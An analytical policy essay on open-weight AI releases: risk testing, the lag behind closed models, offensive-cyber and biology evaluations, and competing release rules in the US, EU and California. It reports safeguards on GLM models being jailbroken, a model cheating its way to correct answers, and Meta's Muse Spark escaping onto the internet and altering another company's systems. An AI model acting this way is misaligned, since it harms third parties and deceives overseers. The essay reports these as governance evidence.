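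OpenAI was thus applying a danger threshold and a comparison with other open models together. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, relied mainly on the comparison for its Inkling models. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) described three sets of tests:

- The company's own tests covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then broader misuse, then harmful requests in 17 languages using text, images and sound.
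- Four outside organisations tested the models before release. They looked at general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, dangerous technical skills, and signs that a model might deceive or sabotage the people using it.
- A fine-tuning study looked for the worst the models could do after retraining.

In the company's own tests, both Inkling models were in line with other open-weight models. From the full set of results, it concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. But it called a finding of no new dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". Inkling handles images and sound and is easy to customize, so the company also asked whether it would make an existing dangerous capability easier to use. This check is sensible because comparing top scores won't show whether a beginner can get the same help with less effort.

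Testing this thorough seems to be rare. For the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their criteria for testing suited to open weights, and most met none. After gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

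### Whether defenders can use the lag

The lag gives defenders adaptation time, or "preparation time" as AISI calls it, but it helps only if they use it. They have to find the weak points, fix them and get the fixes to the people at risk before an open model catches up. The arithmetic is simple:

exposure = time needed for defences + delay in starting − lag

In an invented example, hospitals need nine months to defend themselves against a new kind of attack, and they start on the day a closed model first becomes capable of it. If an open model follows four to seven months later, the hospitals are exposed for two to five months. If they start three months late, they are exposed for five to eight months. If they do nothing, the open model's delay only postpones the attacks.

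Defenders used the time after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that April, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months combined. GLM-5.3's weights came out four to five months after the Mythos announcement, and Fasano et al. found that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on software flaws without human help.

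Because Firefox's code is public, attackers can see some security fixes before users receive them, an interval security engineers call the patch gap. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. An attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked it.

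The $1,000 excludes the cost of the work that led up to it. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall. They reported an unpublished flaw that the most recent attacks had used, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

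Closed models had shown similar skill earlier, so defenders had some warning before an open model could do this kind of work. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. This result can't be used to rank Mythos Preview against GLM-5.3, because Anthropic counted successes per fix, Epoch counted them per browser version, and the attacks had different goals.

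The patch gap is a hard case for the adaptation-time argument. A few months' notice can help a company clear a backlog of old flaws, but every new fix opens the gap again. A burst of fixes, like Mozilla's in April, may give attackers more flaws to exploit. The lasting remedy is to deliver updates faster or keep fixes private until they are ready to release. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow.

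Other tests of GLM-5.3 are less alarming. The security company Irregular asked it to carry out 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source code. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company examined, so the scores may overstate its performance on unfamiliar software. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the Firefox results, because Mozilla released those versions after GLM-5.3 came out.

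Evidence of criminals using these models is thinner than evidence of what the models can do. A consultant at GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). That shows interest, but not how many attacks followed. For GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues defeated the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai.)

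Open models can also help defenders who are left out of a restricted release. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, as Baptista and Chen reported. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, has used GLM-5.2 in its own defence, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right. A small software team may badly need the model, but a hospital with old equipment may be unable to use it in time.

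### Biological misuse and data filtering

The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks, and it refused none of the risky ones. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test.

Answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information needed for a biological attack, and noted that information may not be the main obstacle. But the models in those studies were far weaker than today's. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, meaning it might give beginners real help in creating known biological threats. If open models trail by months, some have probably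 reached that level by now. SaferAI's results make this more plausible, but they don't measure how much a beginner could accomplish.

One proposed remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to recover. OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. The two models scored similarly on biology, so the cut had no clear effect. More thorough filtering might work better. Wallace and colleagues also suggested that if halving the data made little difference, an attacker may gain little by adding it back. Thinking Machines still calls data filtering an open research question. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a developer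 can't remove much knowledge of code without making the model worse at programming.

### Objections to judging a model by comparison

Some safety researchers think that comparing a trailing model with other models misses the main danger, which is that it may already be strong enough to do serious harm. Papadatos says that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could run a trailing model privately and use it through every stage of an attack. They couldn't download Mythos, which was stronger.

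Defenders of the marginal-risk test can answer that blocking a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. This argument holds for Ergo if its dangerous capabilities are no greater than Kimi's, but not for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability, because nothing equally dangerous was available before it.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a rule allows each release to score up to three points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous skills. Ten successive releases that each add two points would all pass, but together they would raise the best open model's score by 20 points. Özcan and colleagues object to OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss partly because it was "based on a moving target". An assessor can reduce this problem by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date. But if the total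 increase is already too large, blocking the next model won't undo the earlier releases.

People can also improve a model after its release. In January 2025, DeepSeek used R1's outputs to teach a Qwen model to reason. That Qwen model had come out months before R1, so nobody testing it at release could have tried this training. OpenAI's attempt to build the most dangerous possible version of gpt-oss has the same weakness, because it could only use methods that OpenAI knew in 2025.

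R1 was open and stronger than Qwen, which supports the usual reply that newer open models will overtake the old one anyway. That reply may fail if a new method suddenly makes many older models dangerous before any stronger open model exists. Developers can allow for this by releasing only models that score well below the danger threshold and by retesting old models when new training methods appear. A bad result would at least warn defenders.

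### Whether theft makes the lag meaningless

A government that steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open model to catch up, so a rule about open-weight releases changes very little for it. The government might even get the model before paying customers do, because developers often keep finished models for months before releasing them.

A government that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing the weights would arm its rivals and expose the theft. Unless the weights leaked further, most other attackers, such as ransomware gangs, would still have to wait for a comparable open model. The lag can therefore protect people from ordinary criminals even if it doesn't protect them from the best-equipped spies.

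A public leak of a closed model's weights would end the lag for everyone at once. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. Kapoor and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to enforce limits on access to a model's weights. The case is weaker evidence about leaks from closed laboratories, because Meta had sent the files to many outsiders.

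## Choosing a rule for open releases

Even after testing a model thoroughly, a developer has no agreed way to decide whether to release its weights. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed four main kinds of rule. A fixed danger threshold most directly addresses what a criminal could do with the weights, but it is hard to define and measure, which is partly why people support the other rules.

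| Rule | What it requires | Who measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness by default | Nothing, unless there is strong evidence of serious harm | Whoever wants to restrict the model | The evidence may come after the weights are public |
| Ceiling tied to other models | A score no higher than that of a named model or group of models | A government testing centre or the developer | Each stronger release raises the ceiling, however dangerous it is |
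| Fixed danger threshold | Results below set limits on tests of dangerous skills | The developer, outside testers or a government | Testers miss a skill, or the limit relies on a poor proxy |
| Staged release | Evidence at each step that wider access is safe | So far, mostly the developer | The last step is irreversible, and a rival may publish first |

### Openness by default

American federal policy has stayed closest to openness by default. The Commerce Department inquiry that Withers answered ended in July 2024, when the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models yet. It advised the government to monitor them and build the capacity to act if that changed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China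 concerns* (2025) reports that the plan cited "geostrategic value" in American open models becoming the foundation for business and research worldwide.

The August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers makes the fullest case for extending this policy to the frontier. It argues that governments don't restrict speech, groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm, and should treat AI the same way. It also argues that a risk estimate should count for less when the people making it have little confidence in it. It found such confidence lacking in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, in which experts disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of AI and could not say whether AI helped attackers more than defenders.

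The essay also argues against making the model the main place to stop misuse. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix flaws, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control the supplies an attacker would need. The essay says that rules aimed at models hurt open developers most. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply with a licensing or liability law, but one that has published the weights can't control what strangers do with them. Exempting small models doesn't solve this, because an open developer faces the full legal risk as soon as its model exceeds the size limit.

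The main danger the essay describes is dependence on a few companies. If open models always trail, anyone who needs the best AI has to rent it on those companies' terms, and can't inspect it or adapt it freely. The essay calls this "digital feudalism". It concedes that openness may not last anyway, since frontier models cost so much that perhaps only companies with other large income can afford to give them away.

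This argument is strongest against a large and permanent gap. A hospital that can download a model four months behind the best is much better off than one with no open model, although it may still have to rent a closed model for its hardest work. The demand for evidence is harder to defend, because a government can end a mistaken delay the next month but can't get the weights back after a mistaken release. Waiting for proof of harm makes more sense for a product that a company can recall.

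That difference between the two mistakes is the best argument for an enforced gap, which would let people learn about a new capability while someone can still switch the model off. Some AI researchers favour such a gap as "precautionary friction", according to AI Frontiers. The two sides are closer on testing than on gaps. The essay would accept a requirement that frontier developers get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testers and document how they weighed the foreseeable risks in their decision. It would also allow restrictions when a model poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce with a less burdensome measure. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks make it easier to argue for restrictions over hacking now than in 2025.

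### A ceiling at the Chinese level

US officials reportedly discussed another approach in July 2026, which would have made it easier for American companies to release open models up to the level of the leading Chinese ones. This is a version of best-open in which only Chinese models count. If K(t) is the best score of any Chinese open-weight model available on date t, an American developer may publish a model with score s when

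s ≤ K(t)

Because nobody can withdraw published weights, K can rise but never fall. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro raised K to 337 on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, at 323, would have passed easily in December. An American model scoring 345 would have to wait, but it could become legal overnight if a Chinese laboratory published a model scoring 350, even though nobody had learned anything new about the American one. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, the American limit would stop rising.

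The ceiling is attractive because a criminal can already download the Chinese model, so blocking an equal American one mostly hurts American developers. But an overall score can hide a lead in a dangerous skill, as GLM-5.3's did, so a sensible ceiling would need a separate limit for each such skill. CAISI already tests Chinese models and could measure these skills.

If American models were allowed to score slightly higher than the best Chinese model, as Withers suggested in 2024, their release would help raise the limit. Suppose the margin is five points and the best Chinese model scores 337. An American company publishes a model that scores 342. A Chinese developer downloads it, improves it and publishes the result at 346, which raises the American limit to 351. Each release complies with the rule, which doesn't require anyone to assess how dangerous the models have become.

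Supporters of matching China fear that American restraint will leave the open market to Chinese companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how low prices and open weights attract users, whose work with the models helps improve them, which attracts more users. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) adds that closed American models can't fully compete, because many customers want cheap models they can modify and run themselves.

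Hedlin thinks American leadership would improve safety too. The United States has about 75% of the world's computing capacity, by one estimate, and a strong safety research community, so its developers are well placed to find safeguards that users can't easily remove, which they could then spread through their own open models. Hedlin also expects a safety agreement with China to be easier if both countries publish frontier models, since each would give up something comparable. To achieve American leadership, he wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also wants closed laboratories to sell open developers the right to distil their models.

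A better American model would win over businesses and researchers, but it would do little about criminals, who can pick whichever model is most useful to them and could still download the more dangerous Chinese one. Competition is therefore a good reason to fund American open models, but a weaker reason to relax safety limits on them. Hedlin's proposal partly reflects this by requiring developers to meet safety criteria to get the money.

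Dario Amodei also doubts that the choice between open and closed models matters most in the contest with China. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI and using it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret and give it only to its army, so rules about published weights wouldn't affect it. He would rather restrict sales of advanced chips to China and stop large-scale distillation. Both measures would also help Anthropic against its competitors, though Amodei says protecting the company from competition has never been his goal.

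### Fixed thresholds in California and Europe

A fixed threshold doesn't move as the frontier advances, but lawmakers need something they can measure. California's legislature chose the scale of training in SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Supporters of open models feared that the original developer would be liable for copies that other people had altered. Amendments shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a covered model, but the original developer could still be liable if fine-tuning that cost less removed the model's safeguards.

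Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to its threshold, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The European Union also uses training compute, with a lower limit. Its AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

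This limit is crude. By Epoch AI's estimates, Llama 3.1 405B is well above it and DeepSeek-R1 well below, although R1 was a much stronger reasoner. The Act lets a developer argue that its model is safe despite its size, and lets the European Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

A weaker model doesn't escape these duties just because a stronger one is already available to download. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act, though Meta declined to sign it. The Code allows lighter checks for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But the reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.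 A developer that uses a more capable rival as its reference must still show that the rival meets these conditions.

Amodei proposes mandatory pre-release tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks in every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He says Anthropic has never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that harmless ones are a public good. But a strict risk limit could have much the same effect as a ban on the strongest open models, because open developers can't rely on account monitoring or filters to bring a dangerous model's risk below the limit.

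Amodei thinks this matters most in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while he thinks defences would take years even in the best case. If defences took two years from the release of a closed model, and an open model followed that release by four months, the public would be exposed for twenty months. A lag that helps browser makers would do very little here, so a rule based only on rank is especially weak for biological risks.

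Amodei acknowledges that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks China might take part because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Without China's agreement, a threshold would bind only developers under the jurisdiction of governments that adopt it.

### Staged release

The other three rules either allow a model's release or forbid it. Staged release adds steps in between. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, argued for this approach in 2023 because some highly capable models would be too risky to publish at first but might become safe to publish later as defences improved. It said developers could meanwhile give researchers and auditors access by other means. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed, and finds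 current governance poorly equipped for models that nobody can recall once they are released.

Thinking Machines Lab has described more detailed steps, in which a developer might give vetted defenders access first, then offer a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own machines, and publish the weights last. At each step, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company adds that developers have to move through the steps quickly, because what defenders learn from a model goes out of date as newer models appear.

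*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes an exchange with leading AI companies, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together on security and against distillation. To get that protection, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases instead of depending on Chinese ones. The rule would be hardest to apply when a scheduled model failed its evaluation, since the company would have an incentive to argue that it had passed.

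Whether a delay helps depends on whom it delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this. It separates sophisticated attackers, who can look for a substitute by stealing weights or distilling a closed model, from ordinary defenders, who mostly can't, and from casual attackers, who use whatever is easy to get. If a group finds a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is

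e^(−λt)

If everyone could use the model at once, a public release would newly equip the share of each group that would otherwise still lack a substitute. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months for a substitute. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one without the release, so publishing at the start would newly equip 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders. On these numbers, withholding the weights holds back a larger share of defenders than of the attackers it is mainly meant to stop.

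Casual attackers can reverse the result, because they have almost no other way to get the capability and a release newly equips nearly all of them. In Commey's model, each of the four policies, from tight control to almost unrestricted release, comes out best under some assumptions, so Commey does not conclude that release is better. How often each policy comes out best depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

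The rates are assumptions, and so is the independence of each group's search. The searches are not independent when a new Chinese open-weight model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. If such a model arrives every few months, everyone waits less, and withholding gives attackers a smaller advantage.

The same assumptions give a way to judge a head start for defenders. It works only if they finish putting protections in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

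μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and attackers keep Commey's value of 0.95, a four-month head start succeeds 42% of the time and a twelve-month one 64%. The chance never rises above 68%, however long the head start, because attackers sometimes get there first. Halving the defenders' average time to three months would raise the four-month success rate to 65%, slightly more than tripling the head start would. Staged release should therefore come with money and staff for the defenders who get early access.

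### US policy in December 2026

The White House's testing framework at first left out open models. President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 calling for voluntary checks of advanced models before release, and officials briefed AI companies on the details on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it didn't clearly define either term. The government would have 30 days to review a model. During that time, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

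The exemption for open models was in doubt from the start. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same briefing said they might include open models later. By 13 August the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). Outsiders have had trouble checking this because the government kept the framework secret. In September, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies got. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished that month. As of early December, the change has not been officially confirmed.

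MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that exempting open-weight models from the review never made sense. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. MacCarthy asks why Meta's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 should spare that model the same scrutiny. It's a fair question, and the exemption also creates a bad incentive, because a developer could avoid government review by publishing its model's weights, which makes the model impossible to recall.

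Extending the framework to open models at the frontier might change little, however. Most open models trail the frontier, so few would count as state of the art. An open model could have the same hacking skills as a closed one that the government reviewed six months earlier and still escape review, because the frontier had since advanced. The framework would need a fixed danger threshold to cover such a model.

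MacCarthy goes further and would ban models that fail a mandatory review. He answers the objection that copies would circulate anyway by pointing out that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on the big cloud services, all of which US law can reach. A ban would probably deter companies and casual users, but it would do less against determined criminals, who could share the files directly, as people did with Meta's first LLaMA, and run some large models on their own machines.

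The administration has separately debated a ban on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the success of Moonshot's Kimi had revived earlier attempts to impose one. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) listed options that officials had considered. One was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would bar American companies from doing business with them without a licence. Another was to let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Amodei opposes a ban because he thinks legitimate American businesses are not the ones most likely to misuse a model.

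None of these restrictions had taken effect by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action against the model developers. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report dated 20 November, described a milder plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hoped this would discourage the use of Chinese models without provoking industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the plan had much support.

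Chinese models are already common in the United States. In October they took the top three places on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks model usage, and a US government website has used one from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would not restrict who can download the weights or require anyone to test them.
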